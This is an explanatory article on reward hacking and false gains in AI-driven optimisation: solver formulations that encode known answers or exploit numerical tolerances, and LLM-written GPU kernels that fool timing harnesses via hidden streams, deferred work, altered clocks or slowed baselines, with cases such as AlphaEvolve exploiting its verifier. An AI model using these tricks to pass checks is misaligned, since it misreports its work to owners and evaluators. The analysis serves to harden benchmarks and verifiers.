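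Even so, the changed problem gives the correct answer to the Olympiad question, the minimum number of tiles, on this 3 × 3 grid. Laying the two longer tiles horizontally, along the top and bottom rows, also gives four tiles and satisfies both inequalities. The changed problem does not give a correct list of all the best arrangements, though, and one small grid does not show that the minimum stays correct on larger ones.

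Robbins and colleagues also found four mismatches among eight pairs of formulations from another research group, one of which was a deliberate simplification. In a disaster-relief problem, the slower formulation requires each region to get its supplies from a single hub, while the supposedly equivalent faster one lets a region use several. Suppose a cheap hub is too slow on its own and a fast hub costs 1. The best plan under the first formulation costs 1, while the second allows an even split between the hubs that meets the time limit on average and costs 0.5. If the single-hub rule matters to the relief agency, the second formulation solves the wrong problem.

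### The 250-fold covering array

The largest speedup Michailidis and colleagues found also depends on what the owner is asking. A covering array is a list of tests for a system with several settings. For any two settings (or any three, and so on), every combination of their values appears in at least one test. For three on-off switches, four tests cover every pair: one with all switches off, and one for each of the three ways to have exactly two on.

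The formulation that solved this problem 250 times as fast as the baseline made two changes. It encoded each combination of values as a single number, which is a standard technique, and it fixed the opening part of the table in advance. Some fixing is harmless because tests can run in any order. For example, a formulation can require the first four tests to set the first two switches to off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. Fixing more than the order can exclude real solutions, and Michailidis and colleagues compare the effect here to that of a streamliner.

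An engineer who needs a set of tests can use any array this formulation returns, after checking it against the baseline's constraints. The whole gain is real for this purpose, because any valid array will do. Another engineer may want to know whether 11 tests are enough. If the restricted formulation has no solution with 11 tests, an array of 11 tests that starts differently may still exist. If it does, an engineer who concludes that 12 are needed will run one test unnecessarily.

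The loop that produced this formulation could not have tested it for the second use. Michailidis and colleagues chose only solvable instances, and they checked each returned answer against the baseline without comparing the full sets of solutions. None of their chosen formulations wrongly reported a test instance as unsolvable, but a search for the smallest array also includes sizes with no solution.

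Voboril and colleagues suggest running the original formulation alongside the streamlined one. The owner can stop early if the streamlined one finds a solution, but only the original can establish that there is none. This makes even a risky streamliner safe to use, though it requires extra processors. Some of the streamliners in their tests cut solving time by up to 99%. Michailidis and colleagues adapted the method to return a single formulation without this fallback. The average speedup was only 1.02, compared with 2.26 for their own best strategy, and in four of the 24 runs the chosen formulation timed out on a test instance.

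### Writing the answer into the formulation

A generator that knows the answer can go much further. If the harness always tests the golf course with 80 guests, the generator can add one constraint:

```
x + y = 29
```

The solver now has almost nothing to prove, and its answer is right. With 60 guests, the same formulation gives 29 carts when 22 would be enough. Checking that answer against the original constraints doesn't reveal the error, because 29 carts satisfy them all. With 100 guests, the solver reports that no solution exists, although 37 carts would be enough.

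For an owner who has only the 80-guest problem, the answer is correct, but the time saving is doubtful because someone had to find the number 29 first. The time spent finding it should count as solving time, unless the answer was already available, in which case there was no need to run the solver. FormuEvo's job-shop formulation is different because it calculates its limit on start times from each instance's data, by building a quick schedule.

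Rewards for turning word problems into formulations often make this possible. In *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model can run code and use a solver for several turns before it submits a final program. It earns 1 point if the program's objective value is within 0.001 of the known optimum, and up to 0.3 for format. The model isn't given the known optimum, but it could solve the problem in an early turn and then submit a program that just minimises the constant it found. Nothing in the reward as described would penalise this. The scorer also doesn't require the solver to prove its answer optimal. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, calling a matching value "a practical proxy, not a certificate of semantic correctness".

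A more ordinary problem is that a wrong formulation can match the correct optimal value by accident. The golf formulation with fractional pull carts would earn full marks at 80 guests. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), specialists examined 6,292 formulations written by language models. For the worst model tested, 31.1% of the formulations with the right optimal value still contained a modelling error. Typical errors included treating a count as a continuous quantity and turning "exactly two" into "at most two". Some of these errors may never affect an answer the owner needs, but the result suggests that a reward for matching values can reinforce wrong formulations fairly often.

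### Mistakes that selection favours

The three-city inequality looks like an honest mistake. It is a familiar constraint missing a condition that a textbook would include, and the omission doesn't make the solver faster on large problems. The constraint x + y = 29 is hard to explain as a mistake, because it has no basis in the problem's description and speeds up the solver only by using a known answer.

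Selection can make accidental errors as harmful as deliberate ones. If a language model writes a hundred inequalities and a few exclude, by mistake, solutions they should keep, the gap score may rank those few at the top. The reported gain then comes from a correctness error.

Training can teach a model to repeat a wrong formulation that matched the known value once by chance. Lu and colleagues sample eight attempts per problem and weight each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight have the same format score and four match the known value, each match gets a weight of 0.94. If only one matches, its weight is 2.47. On a problem too hard for the model, that one match may well be a wrong formulation with a lucky value, and training will then push the model towards it more than twice as strongly as towards each match in a group with four.

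*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training language models to write GPU kernels, describes the same process producing behaviour closer to cheating. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the PyTorch reference program that it was supposed to replace. On tasks where it could not write a working kernel, these copies were probably its only attempts that earned any reward, so training reinforced them. Switching to a stronger model reduced the problem, but that model still rewrote simple operations and left computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. This could be evasion or just a partial attempt, and the researchers dealt with both by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

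The generator's intent matters more when the owner decides what feedback to give. When an inequality fails a check, EvoCut reports which check it failed to the language model and allows up to three retries. This helps a model that has made a mistake, but it would also help one that is trying to do the minimum needed to pass. A proof covering every instance would block wrong inequalities from either model, provided that the generator does not control the translation into Lean, where it could state an easier theorem. Robbins and colleagues propose preventing this by translating directly from a standard modelling language. They also suggest using the language-model verdict, which takes little compute, during the search and saving the full proof for the final formulation.

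## Tolerances: when nearly right is accepted as right

A formulation can match the owner's problem exactly and still produce a wrong answer, because solvers calculate approximately and accept solutions that violate the constraints by tiny amounts. This is usually harmless. But a generator controls the numbers in a formulation, and some numbers can make a tiny violation worth a lot of money or time.

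### Why solvers need tolerances

Most solvers store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits (about 16 in the usual double precision). One tenth has no exact binary form, so a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004. A solver that applied the constraint x ≤ 0.3 literally would reject that result. In *MIP-DD*, Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024) point out that even the order of additions can change a sum.

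Solvers therefore treat small violations as zero. By default, Gurobi lets a solution miss a constraint by up to 0.000001 and counts a variable as whole if it lies within 0.00001 of a whole number, according to its manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. HiGHS's *List of options* gives the same 0.000001 for mixed-integer programs, and its *Feasibility and optimality* gives 0.0000001 for linear programs. Optimality has a tolerance too. Gurobi's *MIPGap* states that the solver stops and reports an optimal result once the gap falls below 0.01% of the incumbent's value.

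The same tolerance value can allow different violations in different solvers. Gurobi's constraint tolerance is absolute, while SCIP divides the violation by the larger absolute value of the constraint's two sides if that exceeds 1. On a constraint with a limit of one million, SCIP's default of 0.000001 allows a violation of about 1.

### A warehouse for one cent

Suppose a company must ship 10 units from a warehouse that costs 1,000 to open. The variable y is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and a Big-M constraint is supposed to prevent shipments from a closed warehouse:

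```
minimise    1000y
subject to  x ≤ 1,000,000y
            x ≥ 10
            y = 0 or 1
```

The right answer is to open the warehouse and pay 1,000. The linear relaxation instead sets y to 0.00001, just enough to let 10 units through, at a cost of 0.01. The solver would normally branch on y because it is fractional, but 0.00001 is within the integrality tolerance, so y counts as zero and the solver can report an optimal cost of 0.01 without branching.

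Presolve might catch an example this small, but the problem is common enough that Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* has a name for it, "trickle flow". The best remedy is a smaller constant. If the warehouse can never ship more than 1,000 units, x ≤ 1,000y is enough, and the leak shrinks to 0.01 units. The owner can also lower the integrality tolerance to its minimum of 0.000000001, which reduces the original leak to 0.001 units, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very tight values may make the solver much slower. A third option is an indicator constraint, which directly requires x to be 0 when y is 0, though it often takes longer to solve.

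A loop that rewards speed could favour the huge constant because it lets the solver stop early. A harness that compares the cost with a known optimum of 1,000 will reject the answer, but one that checks only the constraints, using the solver's own tolerances, will accept it, even though all the time saved comes from a correctness error.

### Units that hide a violation

A generator can also shrink a violation by changing the units. Dividing the golf course's constraint, 4x + y ≥ 80, by 100 million gives:

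```
0.00000004x + 0.00000001y  ≥  0.0000008
```

The two versions are mathematically identical, but a fleet with no carts misses the rescaled one by only 0.0000008, which is within the default tolerance. A checker that tests the rescaled constraint would therefore accept an empty fleet, although testing the original would show that 80 guests have no cart.

D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner (2016), in *Towards an accurate solution of wireless network design problems*, found this effect in realistic plans for a mobile network. A receiver has service if its signal is strong enough compared with noise and interference. Solvers need a linear version of that condition:

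```
signal / (noise + interference)         ≥  δ
signal − δ × (noise + interference)     ≥  0
```

Violating the second line by some amount violates the first by that amount divided by (noise + interference). Noise and interference typically add up to a billionth or less in the model's units, so a violation far below any usual tolerance can mean no service.

On a network with 100 receivers, the commercial solver CPLEX reported that 41 had service, but only 13 did under the power settings it returned. On the largest network, it reported 890, but the true number was 14. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner then multiplied the constraints by a trillion and ran CPLEX again. This time it reported that 28 receivers had service on the first network, and 24 of them did. On the largest, it reported 202, and 200 of them did. A generator rewarded for the reported number of receivers with service would learn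 to leave the constraints unscaled.

Solvers can make this mistake even when no generator is involved. Hoen and colleagues describe a case in which SCIP simplified a problem to a single yes-or-no variable x with the constraint 20,000,007x ≥ 1.198, so x had to be 1. SCIP divided both sides by 20,000,007, which left x ≥ 0.00000006. That limit was smaller than the tolerance, so SCIP deleted the constraint as redundant, which allowed x to be 0. The developers have since fixed this.

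Small violations can also have a large combined effect on the objective. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) tried SCS, an open solver for very large problems, on a planning problem for the Irish electricity grid. At its default tolerance of 0.0001, SCS finished in 40 seconds with a cost of 2.21 million. The true minimum is 2.56 million, so the reported cost was more than 13% too low. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, SCS had not finished after an hour.

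### How often a solver decides wrongly

Such failures are rare on ordinary problems. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) checked every decision SCIP made to close a branch of its search tree. SCIP closed a branch when it accepted a solution there, found no solution to the relaxation, or used the bound to rule out a better solution. They ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver for up to three hours per problem and tested each decision with methods that allow for rounding or avoid it.

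| | 57 easy problems | 50 numerically difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no wrong decision | 55 | 25 |
| Problems with at least one | 2 | 25 |
| Decisions checked | 20.0 million | 8.4 million |
| Share of decisions that were wrong | 0.0002% | 0.0054% |

One wrong decision can ruin a result. On one of the difficult problems, SCIP made a single error in 7,414 decisions and reported that no solution existed, although the optimum is 200. On another, it accepted a slightly infeasible solution with an objective value of 83, while exact arithmetic showed that no feasible solution has a value below 1.2 million.

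Difficult problems of this kind often have coefficients of very different sizes, and a generator can easily write such problems. The low error rates are therefore less reassuring for an automated loop than for a human modeller, because the loop selects for errors that raise the score.

Hoen and Gleixner also tried tightening SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 0.000001 to 0.000000001. This removed the wrongly accepted solutions on several problems, though in some cases only because SCIP ran out of time. On at least two others, SCIP still accepted slightly infeasible solutions. A tighter tolerance reduces the violation that SCIP accepts, but the calculations still contain rounding errors. The search trees also grew considerably, which slowed SCIP and created more chances for error. For one problem, the result could no longer be verified after the change.

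Tightening a tolerance can also cause errors. *Feasibility*, a page in the manual for the AIMMS modelling software, warns that Gurobi may falsely report that a problem has no solution if the tolerance is too low.

### A solution that rounding removed

Hoen and colleagues built MIP-DD, a tool that helps developers find the cause of an error by deleting parts of a problem as long as the solver keeps failing. It reduced one user's problem from 653 variables and 745 constraints to 7 variables and 2 constraints in about four seconds. On the smaller problem, PaPILO, a presolve library that SCIP uses, reported that no solution existed, although one existed within the tolerance.

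PaPILO had tried both values of a yes-or-no variable. The value 0 was impossible. For the value 1, it calculated an upper limit on another variable, which had to be whole and could not be negative:

```
upper limit  =  (4.5999999999998 − 4.6) / 0.0000000164  ≈  −0.00001
```

It rounded this down to −1, the next whole number, and concluded that the value 1 was impossible too. The developers changed the rule so that PaPILO first tries rounding up, here to 0, and checks whether the original constraint still holds within the tolerance.

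Whether PaPILO made an error is debatable. Taken literally, the numbers in the calculation rule out the solution by two ten-trillionths. If 4.5999999999998 should be 4.6 and is off only because of earlier rounding, the owner has lost a good solution for no reason. If the number is exact, PaPILO was right, and the solution passed only because of the tolerance. Checking the returned answer against the constraints can't help here, because a solver that reports "no solution" returns nothing to check.

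### Exact solving and certificates

An exact solver avoids the problem by storing every number as a ratio of two whole numbers, with as many digits as necessary. One third stays one third, so the solver needs no tolerance. Doing every step this way is usually far too slow, so exact solvers do much of the work in floating-point arithmetic and correct the results. For example, they can take an approximate bound, calculate exactly how far off it might be, and weaken it by that amount. The weaker bound is certain to be valid and is often still strong enough to close the branch.

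Hoen and Gleixner could confirm 94% of SCIP's decisions on the easy problems, and 99.7% on the difficult ones, without using the slower exact methods. The faster methods work less well if some variables have no upper or lower limit. On the easy problems with such variables, 30% of the decisions required solving a linear program exactly.

Solving whole problems exactly was still slow at the end of 2024. Hoen and Gleixner gave the exact version of SCIP more than five hours on each of 23 problems where the ordinary version had made errors. For eight of them, it could only narrow the optimum to a range. In 2016, D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner had needed over 20 hours for one wireless network and got no result for the larger ones. Checking a single finished solution is much faster. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner fixed the yes-or-no variables at their values in CPLEX's solutions to the rescaled problems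 and calculated the remaining variables exactly, which took less than a minute per network.

A proof certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning, in a format such as VIPR, that a separate program can check. Hoen and Gleixner propose letting an ordinary solver do the search, certifying the decisions that turn out to be right, and using an exact solver only on branches that the ordinary solver closed by mistake. Their method did not yet cover presolve or cutting planes, which give modern solvers much of their speed. Users of commercial solvers usually get no certificate. Gurobi, for example, states that it cannot provide a mathematical proof that its solution to a mixed-integer program is truly optimal.

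The owner of a loop does not need a certificate for every attempt. Solving the final formulation exactly on a few small instances is one way to apply the substitution test. However, a certificate only covers the problem as written, so a perfect solution to a wrong formulation would also pass.

### Searches that found the gap

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that a search can exploit rounding errors in programs meant to prove a neural network reliable. Jia and Rinard set out to find such errors, but more recent systems have found gaps in the checks on their work without anyone asking them to.

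AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and improve programs that search for mathematical objects. A verifier scores the best object each program finds. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system worked on 67 problems and improved on the best known results for several of them. It also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the verifier. Some of these flaws arose because the verifier checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, only at separate points.

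Such a check can fail on a simple function. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at every one of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A finer grid would expose this function, but a different function would pass the finer grid.

Numerical tolerances in geometry have the same weakness. If a verifier treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a millionth, any set of points squeezed into a circle a millionth wide will pass as equally spaced. AlphaEvolve is good at finding such solutions because one call to a language model can produce a program that tries millions of candidates. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs careful design. For some results they also obtained a formal proof, which leaves no tolerance to exploit.

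Tests of GPU kernels usually accept an output if it is close enough to a reference output. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) wrote nine faulty kernels by hand that imitate typical mistakes of language models and pass a test of this kind with one fixed input size. One multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of 0.01. A stricter test, with varied sizes and a more precise reference, rejected all nine and accepted all 15 correct kernels. Because Sarkar planted the faults, the study shows that a search could pass such a test with a faulty kernel, but not how often this happens.

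Some of the faults had little to do with the tolerance. One kernel failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen sizes but on none of 10 regular ones, so a tighter tolerance at a regular size would not have caught the fault.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 kernels that language models had written and another project's harness had accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, such as whether the kernel gives the same output every time. Most failed because they returned an ordinary number for an infinite or undefined input where the reference did not. Without that check, the share falls to 8.7%. An owner whose data never contain such values may not care about these failures, as with the cumulative products that Zhang and colleagues classed as a hack.

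### An allowance or a gap in the check

A tolerance can state how much error the owner accepts, or it can simply be slack in the check. The two may differ in size:

```
e  =  the answer's true error
a  =  the largest error the owner accepts
c  =  the largest error the check accepts

e ≤ a          the answer is right
a < e ≤ c      the answer is wrong but passes
```

A generator that uses the whole of *a* is doing what the owner wants. For example, Applegate and colleagues accept costs up to 1% above the minimum on very large problems, but require constraint violations to stay below 0.00000001. With these tolerances, their solver handled eight of eleven problems within six days. By contrast, gains from errors between *a* and *c* are reward hacking.

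An owner who leaves the tolerance at c can reasonably accept accidental errors of that size without accepting a generator that exploits the tolerance. The default values exist to allow for accidental errors. Gurobi describes the slightly infeasible solutions that pass as a "gray zone" and says that the solver doesn't explicitly search for them. Rounding errors are usually far smaller than the tolerance and fall in either direction, but a generator selected on its score will push towards the limit every time, always in the direction that improves its score.

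Expressing the largest permitted error in the owner's terms helps the owner judge it. Few owners would agree that 10 units may leave a closed warehouse, though the same tolerance sounds harmless when written as "within 0.00001 of a whole number". An owner can accept or refuse a limit such as "at most 0.01% more expensive than the best plan".

Another test, which the wireless plans failed badly, is to change a constraint's units while keeping the same numerical tolerance. The owner's needs are the same in kilograms and tonnes, so if a solution passes in one unit and fails in the other, at least one of the two checks does not reflect those needs.

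The owner can also repair the solution by rounding the whole-number variables and recalculating the others exactly. If the cost hardly changes, the violation was incidental. In the warehouse example, rounding y to 0 makes the shipment impossible, and setting it to 1 raises the cost from 0.01 to 1,000. D'Andreagiovanni and Gleixner's exact calculation was a repair of this kind. On all ten networks, no power settings could serve every receiver that CPLEX had counted as served in the unscaled problems. For the rescaled problems, such settings always existed, although CPLEX's own settings left a few receivers without service.

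A failed repair proves that the gain depended on the tolerance, but the owner may have allowed it. Suppose a truck has a limit of 10 tonnes and the company doesn't mind an extra 50 kilograms. Repairing a plan that loads 10.05 tonnes would require another trip, but the company is happy with the plan as it is. The simplest solution is to write 10.05 in the constraint and keep the tolerance small. The generator may then use the whole allowance, and the tolerance only has to cover rounding.

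### Lower-precision arithmetic

This question comes up constantly with GPU kernels, because less precise numbers take less memory and are faster to process. Rounding changes a number by at most about 0.000006% in the 32-bit format fp32, 0.05% in the 16-bit format fp16, and 0.4% in bf16, which is also 16-bit. KernelBench's usual tolerance is about 1%, so a kernel can often switch from fp32 to fp16 and still pass. SOL-ExecBench counts this as an exploit if the task required fp32, but a task owner who only needs results to within 1% would call it good engineering.

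The final error also depends on where the kernel uses the lower precision. Suppose it adds a long list of ones in sequence and keeps the running total in fp16. Above 2,048, fp16 can't represent odd numbers, so 2,048 plus 1 rounds back to 2,048 and the total stops growing. The kernel therefore sums 1,000 ones correctly but returns 2,048 for 4,000 ones. A kernel that stores its inputs in fp16 but keeps the total in fp32 avoids this problem, so Shah and Shrestha include a check that a kernel given fp16 inputs keeps a more precise total.

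A single tolerance cannot separate these two kernels reliably. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) measured how much tolerance correct versions of one kernel need. On normally distributed inputs, 0.00625 was enough, but rows of numbers close to zero required 0.125, twenty times as much. A tolerance of 0.125 will miss many errors on the normally distributed inputs. Fixed tolerances can also reject good kernels. In one test, the true value was 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484, but the test rejected the kernel because it compared the result with a lower-precision reference, which gave 0.0018158.

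Developers often respond to such failures by loosening the test. In the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi found about 2.5 loosened tolerances for every tightened one. One current test accepts errors of up to 10,000. Developers probably didn't base that limit on what errors users can live with, so it is very weak evidence of what the owner accepts.

Shi's alternative is a precision plan, which specifies the number format for every stored result and running total, and how accurate functions such as exponentials must be. The kernel may add numbers in any order. For each input, a program called numoracle calculates the largest error that a kernel following the plan could make, and rejects results with larger errors. On one GPU, numoracle detected 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83. Numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels.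 Its error limits depend on assumptions about how rounding errors behave and how the hardware adds numbers, which Shi tested but could not prove.

The plan makes a kernel's tolerance explicit, as writing 10.05 tonnes does for the truck. If it allows fp16 for inputs but requires fp32 for totals, the speed gained from smaller inputs is intended, but speed gained from a less precise total is reward hacking, even on tests where the output happens to be accurate enough. The owner still has to decide what the kernel should match. Shi distinguishes accuracy, which means closeness to the mathematical result, from parity, which means reproducing chosen rounding steps of a trusted program. One kernel failed on parity because it was more accurate than the standard implementation it was supposed to match.

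Some owners don't know how much error they can accept. Someone training a neural network may not know whether less precise totals would harm the finished model. They can't find out by testing the kernel alone. They would have to train the network both ways and compare the results, which may take far more computing time than the faster kernel saves.

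## Speed that exists only in the measurement

A kernel can follow its precision plan exactly and still get credit for speed it doesn't have, because the harness measured its running time incorrectly. In the formula for the reported score, this gain is v(t − u), where t is the true time and u is the reported time. Repeating the measurement exposes a lucky run but not this error, which occurs in every run.

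Most of the evidence comes from GPU code that language models write. The GPU corresponds to the solver, since it is the fixed machine that does the work, and the kernel corresponds to the formulation.

### Work that the clock does not record

A program normally places GPU jobs in a queue, called a stream, and carries on while the GPU works through them. KernelBench's original harness put one time marker in the main stream before the kernel's jobs and another after them. If a kernel put its jobs in a second stream, there was almost nothing between the markers.

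Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model on KernelBench's 250 tasks, with the measured speedup as its reward. In their first version, 82 of the 250 resulting programs (32.8%) used extra streams in this way, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They then made the timer wait for every stream. The final system, which also had several other safeguards, had a mean speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

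Their procedure for handling noise would not have caught the problem. It runs each program for up to 30 minutes on its own GPU and confirms any speedup above 3 on a second GPU. A program with a hidden stream would pass because its false time is very stable.

A kernel can also postpone its work. It returns an object that looks like a finished result but computes its values only when something reads them. The first read happens during the answer check, after the timer has stopped. The answer is correct, but the owner still has to wait for it. Li and colleagues credit GitHub users with finding this exploit.

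Kernels that return stored results are harder to classify. Their output is usually right, so only the time is in doubt. But some of the programs in CUDA-L1's training recognised an input by its address in memory, which can later hold different data, so they sometimes returned the answer to another problem. A few of these wrong answers fell within the tolerance, and the speed gained in those cases came from a correctness error.

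The kernel's code may also be able to change the clock itself, since it often runs in the same process as the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* gives an idea of how common each practice is:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Correctness |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Measurement |
| Work in unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% | Measurement |
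| Stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Measurement, if the owner's inputs will be new |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Mixed |
| Total | 589 | 14.5% | |

The three rows on timing and stored outputs make up just over half of the rejections. The table covers only what the harness's checks and a language model reading the code caught. Any exploit they missed could have spread, because the system showed each round's accepted kernels to the next round of agents.

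One case in *SOL-ExecBench* could have been an accident, since the mistake is easy to make. The kernel used a GPU feature that records a sequence of jobs once and replays it later. The computation ran during the recording, so the output was correct, but the recorded sequence did not include the computation, so the timed replays did nothing.

Li and colleagues also try to limit the harm that an undetected exploit does to training. They use a second language model to inspect any program whose reward jumps, and give it the three most similar known hacks as examples. They also cap each reward at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The cap reduces the influence of a single false result, but a successful hack still earns the highest reward available.

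### A slower baseline

A speedup is a ratio, so a kernel can raise it by slowing the reference program it is compared with. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack KernelBench's harness and another patch each weakness the first one found. On a pooling task, an attacker located the reference program in memory and gave it extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862. This attacker had read the harness's code. A model without that access did not find the same trick in 49 attempts.

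A milder version seems to be common. Zhong and colleagues report that at least nine in ten of the results they sampled from another group's public archive turned on the GPU's fast matrix hardware for the kernel and turned it off before the baseline ran.

If the harness times the baseline again beside each candidate, a candidate can influence the baseline's timing, so a baseline error no longer affects all candidates equally. Timing the baseline once, in advance and in a clean process, prevents this. But Li and colleagues run the two programs side by side, in random order, so that a GPU that is still warming up affects both equally, and timing the baseline in advance loses that benefit.

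A slow baseline can inflate a speedup even when the solver doesn't interfere with the measurement. When Zhang and colleagues let PyTorch use the fast matrix hardware, the speedup of at least one of their seven models fell by half or more on 23.6% of the tasks. Their hidden tests rejected at least one previously accepted kernel on 14.0% of the tasks, and both happened on 2.4%. With the faster baseline and the hidden tests in place, GPT-5.5's best kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks.

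Those surviving gains are probably a fair sign of skill. In the bf16 format, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on tasks that chain several operations. Combining these operations in one kernel avoids writing intermediate results to memory, which matters more when the matrix multiplication takes less time.

Even the answer check can distort a reported speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single-operation tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although none of the kernels had become faster. The average includes only tasks with a correct kernel, and the stricter check excluded many tasks with slow kernels.

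### Telling a false speedup from a real one

Zhang and colleagues audited the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. The two language-model judges both accepted 405, disagreed on 42, and both flagged six. Human reviewers cleared two of those six. The only fault in those two was a loop whose fixed length matched the size of the test data.

The judges were following their instructions when they flagged those two. Their prompt told them to consider whether a kernel is correct for inputs of other shapes, while the paper treats fitting a kernel to the test's shape as legitimate. The paper is inconsistent about this, since one of its appendices describes all six as hacks.

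One of the four kernels the reviewers rejected computed an average loss over about a billion entries but multiplied them by the wrong set of target values. Because the test data were random, the average was almost the same as the correct one. The kernel was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The audit was much better suited to finding correctness errors like this than timing errors, because the five points listed in its prompt were all about whether the computation was right, not about the timer.

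The hardware offers a more direct check on the clock. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* works through the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns:

```
operations needed          2 × 4,096³  ≈  137 billion
peak speed of an H100 GPU  about 990 trillion operations per second
shortest possible time     about 0.14 milliseconds
```

A reading below 0.14 milliseconds means something is wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates a limit like this for each of its tasks and reviews any kernel that appears to beat it. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for kernels on Huawei's AI chips.

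A false time will pass if it is above the limit. For example, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds could pass with a reading of 0.5. The limit can also be wrong, because it assumes that the kernel must perform certain operations. In one KernelBench task, PyTorch multiplies a full matrix by one that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Li and colleagues' model replaced the multiplication with scaling each row, which gives the same result, and its kernel was 64 times as fast. A limit calculated from PyTorch's operations could make this real gain look impossible.

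Measured time can also include more than the computation. Many of the original KernelBench tasks were so small that starting the kernel made up most of the measured time. Suppose a kernel takes 0.010 milliseconds to start and 0.003 to compute. Doubling the speed of the computation then gives a measured speedup of only 1.13 times. Stanford Scaling Intelligence enlarged the tasks to avoid this, which raised the ReLU task's time from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. For an owner who runs thousands of tiny kernels, though, the starting time is part of the true time.

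### Where an exploit acts and what it falsifies

Zhong and colleagues collected 15 known KernelBench exploits and grouped them by what they act on. Eleven attack the evaluation path, the code that runs, checks and times the kernel. Three use the mathematics of the problem, for example by returning the average loss expected on random data. The last skips a redundant step in the task.

This grouping helps in deciding what to repair. All KernelBench tasks share one harness, so a single patch can block an attack on the evaluation path in every task, but fixing a shortcut in a problem may mean replacing the problem.

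However, it doesn't match the division into measurement and correctness errors. Of the 11 attacks on the evaluation path, four make the kernel look faster than it is by using extra streams, postponing the work, leaving it to a background process or altering the clock. One slows the baseline, and another uses stored outputs, which can cause either kind of error. Four cause correctness errors, for example by shrinking the problem or overwriting the inputs so that the reference program makes the same mistake. The last calls PyTorch's own operation where the task required a new kernel, which breaks the benchmark's rules but gives the right answer and doesn't itself create a false speedup.

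Skipping a redundant step produces no error, and neither does returning zeros when the output is always zero. Both are on the list only because the benchmark is supposed to measure skill at writing kernels.

### Preprocessing or hidden work

Many of these faults could occur with a solver. FormuEvo's formulations are programs, and a program could store answers from earlier runs or alter the clock. The risk is smaller if the generator may write only a file of variables and constraints, which contains no code to run. Hidden streams, however, have no close equivalent, because a call to a solver normally returns only when the solver has finished.

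Solvers lack the hardware check, though, because nobody can calculate in advance how many operations a search will need. Presolve alone solved Achterberg's example with 3.4 million yes-or-no variables, so a very short solve time is weak evidence of a faulty clock.

The measurement is most likely to miss time spent before the solver starts, because a solver's own clock usually leaves out the code that prepares the formulation. Suppose a delivery company's baseline takes 100 seconds. A new formulation first spends 50 seconds calculating the best routes between depots, and the solver then takes 20. The score is 80 by the solver's clock. But a company with one problem to solve waits 70 seconds, so the true score is 30 and the other 50 points are measurement error.

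The result changes if the company solves many problems on the same road network, because it can calculate the routes once and keep them. For n problems:

```
true time per problem  =  50/n + 20
```

With ten problems, this is 25 seconds, for a true score of 75. With three or more problems, the formulation beats a rival that takes 40 seconds on each. Whether the same code is hidden work or honest preprocessing therefore depends on how many problems its owner needs to solve. The constraint x + y = 29 in the golf course's problem is an extreme case, since all the work of finding the answer took place before the solver started.

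A formulation can also shift work to after the solver stops, by giving the solver an easy problem and doing the hard part while translating the answer back into the original variables. Robbins and colleagues rule this out by requiring this translation, the backward map, to be fast to compute.

### Better clocks and what they miss

End-to-end timing closes both gaps because it starts the clock when the data arrive and stops it when the owner has a usable answer. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 31 kernel tasks taken from real changes to AI software such as PyTorch. It put each new kernel into the complete system and measured how long a language model took to produce its first token (a piece of text) and each later one. The average speedup was 1.06 for the first token and 0.96, a slight slowdown, for later ones. On average, the models that wrote the kernels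 passed all the unit tests on 43% of the tasks, but they also preserved the language model's accuracy and the system's speed on only 19%.

Huang and colleagues argue that such scores are hard to fake, because a faster system is what the user wants. This is plausible, but they did not test it by attacking the benchmark. The low speedups don't show that gains measured on isolated kernels are false, since the baseline here is code that experts wrote and reviewed. The figure of 1.06 also depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which scored 1.375 on a small number of correct kernels, while the other four models averaged 0.98.

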